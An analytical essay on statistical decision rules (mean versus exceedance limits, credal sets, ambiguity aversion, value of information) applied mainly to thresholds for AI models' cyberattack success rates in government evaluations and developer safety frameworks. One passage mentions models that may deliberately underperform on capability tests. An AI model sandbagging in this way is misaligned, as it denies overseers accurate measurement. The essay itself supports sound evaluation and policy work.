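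Two bounds show how far the rules can diverge. If the limit is L and the probability of exceeding it is *e*, the average can be as high as L + e − Le. This happens when every rate below the limit is only just below it and every rate above it is 100%. With a 3% limit and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the average could be almost 8%. By Markov's inequality, the probability of exceeding L is at most q/L if the average is *q*. An average of 9% is therefore compatible with a 90% chance that the true rate is above 10%. With that 10% limit, the average alone guarantees a chance below 5% only if it is under 0.5%.

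With smooth distributions, the mean rule is rarely the stricter one. Analysts often describe uncertain accident rates with a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Its mean exceeds its 95th percentile only if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. The mean rule is much more likely to be stricter when there is a small chance that the system behaves quite differently from what the analyst mainly expects, such as when a curve that seemed to have levelled off keeps rising.

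### When a Bayesian would use the exceedance rule

A Bayesian regulator can justify the exceedance rule if each type of wrong verdict carries a fixed loss. Suppose the loss is *a* for clearing a system whose true rate is above the limit, *b* for flagging one whose true rate is below it, and zero for a correct verdict.

1. If the regulator clears the system, the verdict is wrong with probability *e*, so the expected loss is ea.
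2. If the regulator flags it, the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − e, so the expected loss is (1 − e)b.
3. Flagging is better when ea > (1 − e)b, which is the same as e > b/(a + b).

The cut-off is 5% when a = 19b. Suppose wrongly flagging a system causes a loss of 10 units and wrongly clearing one causes a loss of 190. Clearing the two-curve system then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 190 = 38 units, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 units, so the regulator should flag it. The regulator should clear it only if the loss from a wrong clearance were less than four times the loss from a wrong flag.

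This is still ordinary Bayesian averaging, but for a different event. The regulator needs the probability that the true rate is above 10%, whereas the analyst's 9% is the probability that an attack succeeds.

The same formula applies to the organisation's decision about the safeguard. If curve B is right, going without the safeguard costs 25 units on average instead of 10, so that mistake costs 15. If curve A is right, buying the safeguard wastes 5. The cut-off is therefore 5/(15 + 5) = 25%, which is the weight on curve B at which the expected loss reached the safeguard's price earlier. With only two curves, the mean rule with a limit of 10% is equivalent to an exceedance rule that allows a 25% chance of being over the limit.

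A tolerance of 5% would be too strict for this organisation, because it would mean paying 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 9. To justify that tolerance, mistakenly going unprotected would have to cost 19 × 5 = 95 units more than the safeguard, for an expected loss of 105 on curve B. A single attack that costs 100 units if it succeeds cannot produce an expected loss that large. The equivalence also no longer holds with more than two curves. Wrongly clearing a system costs the organisation 1 unit if the true rate is 11% and 80 units if it is 90%, so no fixed value of *a* describes both mistakes.

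### Does crossing the limit cause harm?

One answer is that the jump in losses at the limit is only a convention. A system that succeeds in 9.9% of attempts is almost as dangerous as one that succeeds in 10.1%. On this view, *a* and *b* are penalties that someone wrote into a rule, and a regulator who wants to reduce harm should estimate the harm directly. The penalties are still real losses for whoever bears them, like the builder's liability in Baron's bridge example.

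The other answer is that harm can jump, because attackers respond to their chance of success. A criminal who pays $20 per attempt and gains $200 from each success makes money only if more than 10% of attempts succeed. If all criminals faced these figures, there would be few attacks below a 10% success rate and many above it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected annual harm from cyberattacks by multiplying much the same factors as SaferAI, and it allows AI to increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. If the number of attempts depends on the success rate, harm is no longer proportional to that rate. But criminals' costs and gains vary widely, so harm would rise over a range of success rates instead of jumping at one. A limit of exactly 10% is therefore probably a convention, even if harm does rise steeply somewhere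 near it.

The exceedance rule, though a convention, gives developers a better reason to test than the mean rule does. Under the mean rule, the two-curve system passes with no further tests. Ten runs at 100M tokens would have a 22% chance of raising the average above 10%, so a developer who wants to keep its clearance would prefer not to run them. Under the exceedance rule, the system fails at first, and the same ten runs would have a 49% chance of changing that to a pass. But the exceedance rule gives a developer no reason to reduce a 4% chance of having built something extremely dangerous, because that chance is already within the tolerance.

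### Nuclear plants and safety-critical software

The NRC compares means with its limits. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, it adopted mean estimates partly because cost-benefit analysis normally uses them. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to a plant's licence, it also tells operators to use means. It regards a change as very small if it raises the mean frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year.

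This applies mainly to uncertain numbers within an agreed model, such as the failure rate of a pump. When the model itself is in doubt, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty relies largely on sensitivity studies, in which analysts repeat the calculation with another reasonable assumption and check whether the result still meets the guideline. Curves A and B differ in shape, so an analyst following this guidance would probably treat the choice between them as model uncertainty. The analyst might calculate a success rate of 5% with curve A and 25% with curve B, which is well over the limit. The operator would then have to justify relying on curve A or reduce the risk. A regulator that uses averages can still object to a system whose average is within the limit.

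Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down a reactor, usually state how confident they are that its failure rate is below a limit. For example, they might claim to be 99% confident that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This is an exceedance rule with a tolerance of 1%. With no other evidence, supporting the claim takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, because software that failed once in 1,000 demands would have a 1% chance of passing them all.

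Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and their colleagues have studied what such a claim implies about the average. In the worst case, the average is L + e − Le, as given above. Someone who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1% can guarantee only that the average is below about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed limit. Almost all of that 1.1% comes from the 1% of doubt, so more confidence helps much more than a lower limit. To guarantee an average of 0.1%, an engineer could show with 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%. A regulator who wants to limit the average success rate of an AI system would have the same difficulty with a claim made at 95% confidence.

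### What AI frameworks specify

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based at least on capabilities, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests failed to bring out everything a model can do. Signatories can express their risk estimates as numbers, categories or probability distributions, and the Code doesn't specify whether to use a mean or a percentile. A safety margin can serve the same purpose as an exceedance rule, but only if someone decides how large it should be.

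*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more quantitative arrangement, modelled partly on nuclear power and aviation. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. Policymakers would also have to choose which statistic to compare with the limit, since a regulator could clear or reject the two-curve system under the same 10% limit, depending on the statistic used.

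The leading developers describe their limits mostly in words. Anterola and colleagues compared the versions in force in mid-2026. Google DeepMind's limit for cyberattacks was reached when a model provided enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Read literally, "expected" means an average, but the company gave no figure. Anthropic had no limit for cyberattacks. For chemical and biological weapons, it asked for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe.

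OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a numerical test. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated evaluations that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a judgment based on all the evidence. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it accounts for this uncertainty, but does not explain how. It comes closest to naming a statistic when discussing models that may be deliberately underperforming, for which one option is to use a conservative upper bound on the results.

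When developers are unsure, they seem to follow something closer to an exceedance rule. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest danger level, Critical, covers models that can carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced stricter security for a coming model, Astra, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Some work with Astra stopped until it met the new requirements. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the Critical threshold. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier taken precautions against biological misuse without being sure that a model had crossed the relevant limit.

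OpenAI presumably used "cannot rule out" to mean some probability large enough to matter. Taken literally, the phrase sets a tolerance of zero, and no finite number of tests could clear a model. By the formula above, any higher tolerance implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. A company that takes precautions at a 20% probability but not below it is acting as if wrongly clearing a model were four times as harmful as wrongly flagging it. If developers published their tolerance, outsiders could judge whether that ratio was reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, which gives it an opportunity to publish its tolerance.

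### A limit at zero

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that any outsider could check. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, at a rate distinguishable from zero with 100M tokens per attempt. The test would use a fixed set-up and a number of runs announced in advance. This is the lowest of several proposed steps. Higher ones cover finding unknown vulnerabilities and breaking into hardened networks.

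To prevent the verdict from depending on one noisy run, they state the rule in terms of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a success rate. The developer would have to act when its lower bound is above zero. For a 95% interval, the lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time. After one success in ten runs, it is the solution of

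1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which is about 0.25%. That is above zero, and so is the lower bound after one success in any number of runs, at any level of confidence short of 100%. After no successes, the lower bound is exactly zero. The rule is therefore the same as flagging a model that succeeds at least once, and one noisy run can still decide the verdict.

Flagging a model after one success is still defensible. A model cannot complete a 32-step attack through measurement error, so one completion proves that its success rate is above zero. But this proof needs no confidence interval, so the strictness of the rule depends on the number of runs and the token budget.

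By the calculation for repeated attempts, a regulator following this rule with ten runs would flag a system on curve A 40% of the time and one on curve B 94% of the time. The table compares this rule with the exceedance rule, using a 10% limit, a 5% tolerance and the analyst's initial weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the analyst updates after the runs.

| Runs at 100M tokens | Flagged after any success: curve A | Flagged after any success: curve B | Successes needed under the exceedance rule | Flagged under the exceedance rule: curve A | Flagged under the exceedance rule: curve B |
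|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 94% | 1 | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.7% | 2 | 26% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% | 6 | 4% | 99% |

With ten runs, the two rules happen to give the same verdicts. With more runs, the exceedance rule separates the curves better. The any-success rule flags a system on curve A more often as runs are added, and with 50 runs it flags systems on both curves almost every time. Flagging both is correct if the aim is to catch every system that can ever succeed, because both curves describe such a system. But a developer could lower the chance of a flag by doing fewer runs, so Anterola and colleagues want the number fixed in advance, though they do not say what it should be.

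The two rules also place the burden of proof differently. The any-success rule clears a model that nobody has tested. The exceedance rule flags the two-curve system from the start, and it takes seven failed runs in a row to bring the weight on curve B below 5%. A regulator who did not want to rely on weights could use the upper end of a confidence interval and clear a system only after showing with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 10%. That would take 29 runs without a success, and a system on curve A would pass only 23% of the time. With more runs, the regulator could allow some successes and clear such a system more often.

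### The completion counts

Real results on "The Last Ones" are as sparse as those in the example. The intervals below are 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals computed from the counts. Each attempt had 100M tokens.

| Model | Completed runs | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
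| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Anterola and colleagues list the three models without a completed run as having a success rate below 5%. The counts cannot support this, because a system with a true rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, and even one with a rate of 20% would do so 11% of the time. The number of steps completed is better evidence that the models differed. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and GPT-5.5 completed 22.

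For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues use OpenAI's figure of two completions, but AISI reported three in ten. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it does not change the verdict if the limit is zero. It would change the verdict if the lower bound had to exceed 5%, because the bound is 2.5% for two successes and 6.7% for three. This supports setting the limit at zero, which Anterola and colleagues consider harder to dispute than a particular percentage.

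Under the proposed rule, a single success can decide a model's category. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two institutes concluded from the one completion that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has initial access. The rule would put it in the same category as Mythos Preview, which completed six runs. But if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, another ten runs would have a 35% chance of producing no successes, which would put it in the same category as Opus 4.6.

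The proposal also leaves a gap between its rule and the reason for it. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, an average, as their basic measure, and estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of harm a year. They stress that their inputs are rough and say the rule would stand even if the figure changed. They have not yet calculated how uncertain the total is, so a regulator could compare their estimate with a limit on the mean but could not use it to apply an exceedance rule.

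### A limit needs a token budget

The verdict depends on the token budget as much as on the statistic. At 10M tokens, the success rate is 4% on curve A and 10% on curve B. Neither exceeds the 10% limit, so the system passes under both rules. At 100M, it passes under the mean rule but fails under the exceedance rule. At 1B, the mean is 13% and it fails under both. If a regulator sets a 10% limit without specifying a token budget, it is unclear which of these verdicts should apply.

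AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2M tokens and 30% at 50M shows the same problem. The model would be under a 10% limit at the smaller budget and far over it at the larger one. A rule that flags the model after any success in ten runs would catch it 40% of the time at 2M tokens and 97% at 50M. AISI therefore wants policymakers and developers to have accurate estimates of the most a model can do, instead of its score at one fixed budget.

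Anterola and colleagues fix the budget for the opposite reason, so that results from different companies are comparable. They acknowledge that a model with no completions at 100M tokens might succeed with more. They cite AISI's study of its simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, as evidence that the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget without levelling off. The study found gains of up to 59% between 10M and 100M tokens and no plateau, but these were gains in the number of steps completed. The best run completed only 22 of the 32 steps, so the rate of complete success stayed at zero. How quickly that rate rises with the budget is therefore less certain.

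A fixed budget is useful for comparing models, but an attacker can exceed it. A regulator could keep 100M tokens as the standard test budget and also ask for the predictive probability at the largest budget an attacker could plausibly afford. That probability would depend on extrapolation, and therefore on the weights given to curves like A and B. The regulator could also retest a model as token prices fall, since a budget that is unrealistic at release may become affordable later.

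The newest results are far from any limit discussed here. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Succeeding in 12 of 12 runs gives a lower bound of 74% for the true success rate, so a regulator with a 10% limit would flag GPT-6.2 Astra under every rule above.

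The token budget would still have changed the measured rate. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1M tokens and cost $168. With the 50M cap from AISI's earlier hacking study, at most half of the runs could have finished. A regulator with a 10% limit would probably have flagged the model anyway, but one with a 60% limit might have cleared it.

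Even a 100% success rate on Zero Energy is not the chance of breaking into a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. The verdicts agree with OpenAI's. Three months before AISI published its results, the company had placed GPT-5.6 Sol at its lower level, High, and Astra at Critical.

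## When the probabilities over curves are themselves in doubt

The calculations so far assume that the analyst's weight of 0.2 on curve B is correct. That weight is based partly on tests at small budgets, where the two curves differ little, and partly on a guess about how often such curves level off. Suppose the evidence only narrows the weight to between 0.1 and 0.4. For one attempt at 100M tokens, the average success probability is then between 7% and 13%, and the expected loss without the safeguard is between 7 and 13 units. The 10-unit safeguard is better only if the weight is above 0.25, the middle of the range.

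An analyst in this position can use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions compatible with the evidence. In the example, the set contains one distribution for each weight from 0.1 to 0.4. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, names the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley among those who defended the idea, which statisticians call imprecise probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian's credal set has only one member. The analyst makes no claim about how likely each weight is, so a credal set differs from a uniform distribution over the weights, which would treat them as equally likely.

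### Choosing with a range of expected losses

The organisation needs a further rule to compare a range of 7 to 13 with a fixed cost of 10. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one in 1989, which is to judge each option by its worst expected loss over the set. That loss is 13 without the safeguard and 10 with it, so the organisation should buy the safeguard. The worst case here means the least favourable weight rather than the worst outcome, a loss of 100. A less cautious organisation could mix the worst and best expected losses in fixed proportions, and would then buy the safeguard only if the worst made up more than half of the mix.

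Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Buying the safeguard is best for weights above 0.25 and going without it is best for weights below, so the rule permits both. Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every distribution. Neither choice is better at every weight, so this rule also permits both.

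The two rules can lead to different choices when there are more options. Suppose the organisation could also buy a partial safeguard that costs 5.5 units and stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An option's regret at a given weight is its expected loss minus that of the best option at the same weight. The last column below shows each option's largest regret across the weights.

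| Option | Expected loss, weight 0.1 | Expected loss, weight 0.25 | Expected loss, weight 0.4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Partial safeguard | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | 2 |
| Full safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Levi's rule excludes the partial safeguard because it is not the best option at any weight. Walley's rule permits it because neither alternative beats it at every weight. Someone minimising the largest regret would choose it, while someone minimising the worst expected loss would still choose the full safeguard.

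Permissive rules do not answer the organisation's original question. Hill reports that some philosophers accept this and think rationality offers no further guidance. Others suggest keeping the status quo, postponing the decision or choosing at random. Levi allows a decision-maker to choose among the admissible options by their security, meaning how bad things could get. The full safeguard is more secure whether one compares expected losses (10 against 13) or actual losses (10 against 100). Keeping the status quo would usually mean going without the safeguard, so the decision would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

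The worst-case rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on which weights the analyst includes in the set. If the upper limit were 0.24 instead of 0.4, the worst expected loss would be 9.8 and the organisation should decline, but at 0.26 the loss would be 10.2 and it should buy. If the analyst claimed complete ignorance and allowed every weight from 0 to 1, the organisation would pay up to 25 units, as if it were certain of curve B.

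A common reply is that the set should represent the analyst's beliefs, which can be narrower than what the evidence strictly allows. But Hill describes a mathematical result about two people who follow the worst-case rule and value outcomes alike. The first is at least as averse to uncertainty as the second exactly when the first person's set contains the second's. A narrow set could therefore reflect good information or a high tolerance for uncertainty, and nobody could tell which from the person's choices. This is awkward for a board that wants the analyst to supply the facts and expects to decide for itself how cautious to be.

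### Matching confidence to the stakes

One response is to keep several sets of probability distributions, some wider than others. In *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983), Gärdenfors and Sahlin represent beliefs by a class of distributions and rate each one's reliability. Under their rule, the decision-maker discards the distributions that are not reliable enough, then chooses the option with the best worst-case expected utility across the rest.

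Suppose the analyst considers weights from 0.15 to 0.24 quite reliable and the rest of the range from 0.1 to 0.4 less so. If the organisation keeps only the quite reliable weights, its worst expected loss without the safeguard is 9.8, and it should decline to buy the safeguard. If it keeps the whole range, it should buy it. To apply the rule, the organisation therefore needs some way to choose how reliable a weight must be to be kept.

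Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, ties that demand to the stakes. Hill represents a person's confidence with a nested family of credal sets. The larger the set, the more confident the person is in whatever holds throughout it. The analyst might be fairly confident that the weight on curve B is between 0.15 and 0.24, and very confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4. Under Hill's principle, the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in it. If a successful attack would cost $1 million, the organisation might use the wide set and buy the safeguard for $100,000. If the attack would cost $1,000 and the safeguard $100, it might use the narrow set and decline.

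An ordinary Bayesian whose utility is linear in money would make the same choice in both cases, since every amount has shrunk by the same factor. So would someone who applied the worst-case rule to a single fixed set. Hill argues that rationality doesn't require the choices to match, and that it can be sensible to act on a hunch when little depends on it. Hill's account also separates beliefs from caution, because the analyst supplies the nested sets and the board decides how much confidence each level of stakes requires. However, someone still has to set the boundaries of the sets, and near a weight of 0.25 a small change in a boundary can reverse the decision.

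### Known odds, unknown odds and the smooth model

Much of this work began with an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. If they were maximising expected utility, they would have to consider both colours likelier from the known urn than from the unknown one, which is impossible because the probabilities of black and white add up to 1 for each urn. The worst-case rule can explain the preference. If the chance of black from the unknown urn is anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from that urn has at worst a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the known urn.

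Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. It is common but not universal. Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. The chance of winning is then about 10%, close to the 9% in the running example, so Ellsberg's original experiment may be a poor guide to how people treat unlikely events.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a different explanation in 2005, the smooth ambiguity model. It keeps precise second-order probabilities but does not reduce them to a single average. Stated in terms of losses, the value of an option is

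Σ wᵢ φ(Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the expected loss on curve *i* and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this leads to the same choices as the ordinary average. If φ curves upwards, a high expected loss on one curve counts for more than its share. Suppose φ squares the expected loss, and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2:

1. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 5 on curve A and 25 on curve B.
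2. The squares are 25 and 625, and their weighted average is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 625 = 145.
3. The square root of 145 is 12.0, so going without the safeguard is as bad as a certain loss of 12.0 units.

The organisation should therefore buy the safeguard at 10. For the well-tested system with a known success rate of 9%, the corresponding figure is 9, so the organisation should decline. The weight at which the decision changes falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Ordinary risk aversion would not produce this difference between the systems.

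Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, defends separating physical uncertainty, which is about what a given mechanism will produce, from model uncertainty, which is about which mechanism is the right one. For a capability curve, the first is sampling randomness and the second is doubt about the curve itself. Marinacci thinks a person may reasonably have different attitudes to the two. He accepts that all uncertainty relevant to a decision ultimately depends on what the decision-maker knows, but defends the distinction on practical grounds.

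This concession matters because the model's result depends on how the analyst divides the uncertainty between chance and doubt about which curve is correct. An analyst who treated all of it as chance would value going without the safeguard at 9 units, and one who separated the two curves would value it at 12. One who could describe every cause of success, and so replaced the curves with a list of certain successes and certain failures, would get √(0.09 × 100²) = 30. All three assign a 9% probability to a successful attack, so the ordinary average is 9 units in each case.

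Experiments also cast some doubt on Ellsberg's preference as a model of good judgment. *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries* (Halevy and Ozdenoren, 2022) reviews studies in which people chose between ordinary lotteries and two-stage lotteries with stated odds. People who multiplied out the two stages correctly tended to be neutral towards ambiguity. Several groups have replicated this, one with a representative sample of Americans, although the link was weaker among French engineering graduates. Halevy and Ozdenoren also prove that, under their assumptions, anyone who always reduces a two-stage lottery to its final odds cannot be averse to ambiguity.

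Klibanoff and colleagues prefer the view that people reduce a two-stage lottery to a single set of odds when the odds are known, but not when they come from people's own beliefs. This doesn't describe behaviour in the experiments well, since many ambiguity-averse people avoid two-stage lotteries even when they know the odds. It could still be a good rule to follow. Halevy and Ozdenoren leave open whether a sound reason for avoiding ambiguity might explain how people treat lotteries, rather than the reverse.

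### Bayesian objections

A Bayesian can average over the uncertain weights, as in the reply to the regress objection. If every weight from 0.1 to 0.4 is equally likely, the average is 0.25 and the expected loss is exactly 10, so buying and declining are equally good. A distribution that leaned slightly towards lower weights would favour declining, and one that leaned towards higher weights would favour buying. The decision therefore depends on the shape of a distribution that the analyst had no grounds for choosing. The Bayesian can reply that a wrong choice raises the expected loss by at most 3 units anywhere in the range. For a decision this close, settling on a rough distribution seems better than a long dispute about rules. This reply is weaker when the range is wide and the losses are large.

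A second objection is that people with credal sets can make trades that are certain to lose money. Suppose the organisation owns a ticket that pays 100 if the attack succeeds. The ticket is worth between 7 and 13, so E-admissibility allows the organisation to sell it for 8. The next day, with no new evidence, it may also buy the ticket back for 12, which leaves it 4 poorer whether or not the attack succeeds.

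The philosopher Adam Elga made a related argument in 2010, using two bets offered one after the other. In the running example, the first could be a ticket that costs 9 and pays 100 if the attack succeeds, and the second a ticket that costs 90 and pays 100 if the attack fails. Someone with the credal set may refuse both, because each could be worth less than its price. But the two together cost 99 and are certain to pay 100. Elga argued that no rational person who knew both offers were coming would refuse both, and concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities.

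The usual defence is to choose a plan for the whole series. "Refuse both" is worse than "accept both" at every weight, so neither Levi's rule nor Walley's would permit it as a plan. Another defence is to set fixed trading limits. Hill points out that the classic argument for precise probabilities assumes everyone has one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Someone who buys the ticket only at 7 or less and sells it only at 13 or more cannot suffer a certain loss from any combination of trades. These defences seem adequate for an organisation with a written policy, but less so for a committee that takes each decision separately without considering earlier ones.

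### When free information seems harmful

The third problem, which statisticians call dilation, is that learning something can make a precise probability imprecise, whatever one learns. Suppose an analyst with almost no evidence can say only that the probability of curve B is between 10% and 90%. Someone who knows the right curve tosses a fair coin, hides it, and reports only whether it matches the curve, with heads matching B and tails matching A. Before the report, the probability of heads is 50%. Afterwards, it equals the probability of curve B if the report is "match" and of curve A if it is "no match", so either way it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

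Now suppose the analyst can pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 on heads. Before the report, the ticket is worth 50, so the analyst should buy it. After either report, its worst-case value is 10, so an analyst who follows the worst-case rule will refuse it. Knowing this in advance, the analyst would pay to avoid hearing the report. Good's proof about free evidence rules this out only for an analyst with a single distribution.

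Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that the harm disappears under the worst-case rule if the person can commit in advance to a policy and the available policies include ignoring the information. For example, the analyst could commit to buying the ticket regardless of the report, which guarantees an average value of 50 before subtracting the ticket's price. Iskandar also gives a small example in which a person who must respond to the signal does worse than with no signal. Organisations can usually ignore an inconclusive test, so dilation is a reason for them to decide before testing how they would respond to each result, not a reason to avoid testing.

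### Low probabilities from poor data

Poor data can also affect a computed probability in ways that make it doubtful. Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson studied this problem in 2019 in satellite operations, where operators must decide whether to move a satellite out of another object's path. Operators estimate how closely the two will pass, then calculate the probability of a collision from that estimate and its likely error.

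Suppose, with invented figures, that the objects collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other, and that the error follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in two directions. The computed probability of collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and it then equals 1 − exp(−10²/(2σ²)). This falls as the tracking gets worse, from 39% if σ is 10 metres to 0.5% if it is 100 metres and 0.005% if it is 1 kilometre. An operator who moves the satellite only when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would therefore never move it with the poorest tracking, even if the objects were about to collide.

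Balch, Martin and Ferson proved the false confidence theorem, which Martin (2025) restates in *Possibilistic inferential models*. It covers any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any such method, some false hypothesis will receive more than 99% probability in more than 95% of repeated samples, and the same holds for any other percentages below 100%. In the satellite case, the false hypothesis is that the objects will miss each other. Because the theorem holds for every prior distribution, Martin attributes the problem to probability itself and proposes replacing it with possibility theory, a form of imprecise probability.

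Critics object that the theorem concerns only trivial hypotheses, such as the claim that an unknown quantity is not exactly 3. Martin replies that false confidence also affects ordinary hypotheses, and that a hypothesis covering a small range of values can still be true. The satellite case supports this, because a collision corresponds to a tiny share of the possible distances but is the event operators care about most.

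A better Bayesian reply is that the theorem concerns how often a method misleads when a particular hypothesis is false. If the prior is sound, collisions will occur in about 0.005% of the cases to which the method gives that probability. Most objects tracked this poorly will miss each other. The operator's mistake is to treat a low probability from poor tracking as a reason to stop looking, when better tracking would cost little and could change the decision.

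The theorem does not apply directly to curves A and B, because it requires a continuous distribution and the analyst has only two candidates. Poor tests also have a different effect here. Runs at 1M tokens cannot tell the curves apart, so they leave the weight on curve B at 0.2 and the predictive probability at 9% instead of pushing them towards zero. If curve B were right, ten runs at 100M tokens would leave the analyst more than 95% sure of curve A only if all ten failed, which would happen 5.6% of the time.

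The satellite effect also doesn't generally appear when a regulator asks whether an unknown success rate exceeds 10%. With a uniform prior and no data, the probability that the rate exceeds 10% is 90%, so it takes evidence to make the system look safe. The effect could return if the analyst listed many possible curves and only a few were dangerous. If a hundred curves had equal weights and only one rose steeply, that dangerous curve would start with a weight of 1%, and tests at small budgets might never raise it. The low probability would then reflect how the analyst wrote the list. A regulator should therefore ask for the probability before testing as well as after.

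### The value of testing over a credal set

If the organisation is unsure of the weights, it is also unsure what a test is worth. At a weight of 0.2, perfect information about the curve was worth 3 units. At 0.1 it is worth only 1.5, because the organisation would probably be right to decline anyway. The value peaks at 3.75 at a weight of 0.25, where the two choices are equally good, and falls back to 3 at 0.4. Checking only the ends of the range, 0.1 and 0.4, would miss this peak.

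Iskandar (July 2026) proves that this pattern is general. The value of perfect information is a concave function of the probability distribution, so its minimum over the credal set is always at a corner, but its maximum may be inside. If a finite number of distributions generate the set, an analyst can find the maximum by linear programming.

Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who follows a particular rule for credal sets. Under the worst-case rule, without learning the curve first, the organisation buys the safeguard at a cost of 10. If it could learn the curve first, its worst expected cost would be 7, at a weight of 0.4, so the information is worth 3. That is within the range of 1.5 to 3.75, but in other cases the worst-case value can fall outside the range. Suppose one option gains 1 in good times and loses 1 in bad, another does the reverse, and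 nothing is known about which times are coming. Perfect information guarantees a gain of 1 instead of a possible loss of 1, so it is worth 2 under the worst-case rule. For a Bayesian with any single probability, it is worth at most 1. If the person can toss a coin to choose between the options, the worst-case value also falls to 1.

Iskandar applies the method to a standard model of chemotherapy side effects. Doctors can give ordinary care or add a treatment that keeps more patients out of hospital. Three defensible estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality combine to make twelve probability distributions. Under the reference distribution, the treatment is better by about £150 per patient, and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. Across the credal set, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514. The best choice also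 changes, with the treatment better under distributions based only on the trial and ordinary care better under those with a more conservative estimate of the treatment's effect.

| Value needed to justify research (per patient) | Reference distribution only | Whole credal set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the distribution |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

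If research must be worth £250 to be justified, someone who looked only at the reference distribution would miss how much the conclusion depends on that distribution. Under the worst-case rule, perfect information is worth about £189, so the research would not be justified.

The upper figure of £514 depends on including mixtures of the twelve distributions in the set. None of the twelve alone gives more than £349. The £514 comes from a mixture of two of them, with weights of 0.37 and 0.63, at which the two treatments are equally good. Iskandar includes all such mixtures but does not claim that any particular weights are correct. Someone who treated the twelve as separate scenarios would get an upper figure of £349, and a research programme that needed £400 would then look clearly unjustified instead of debatable.

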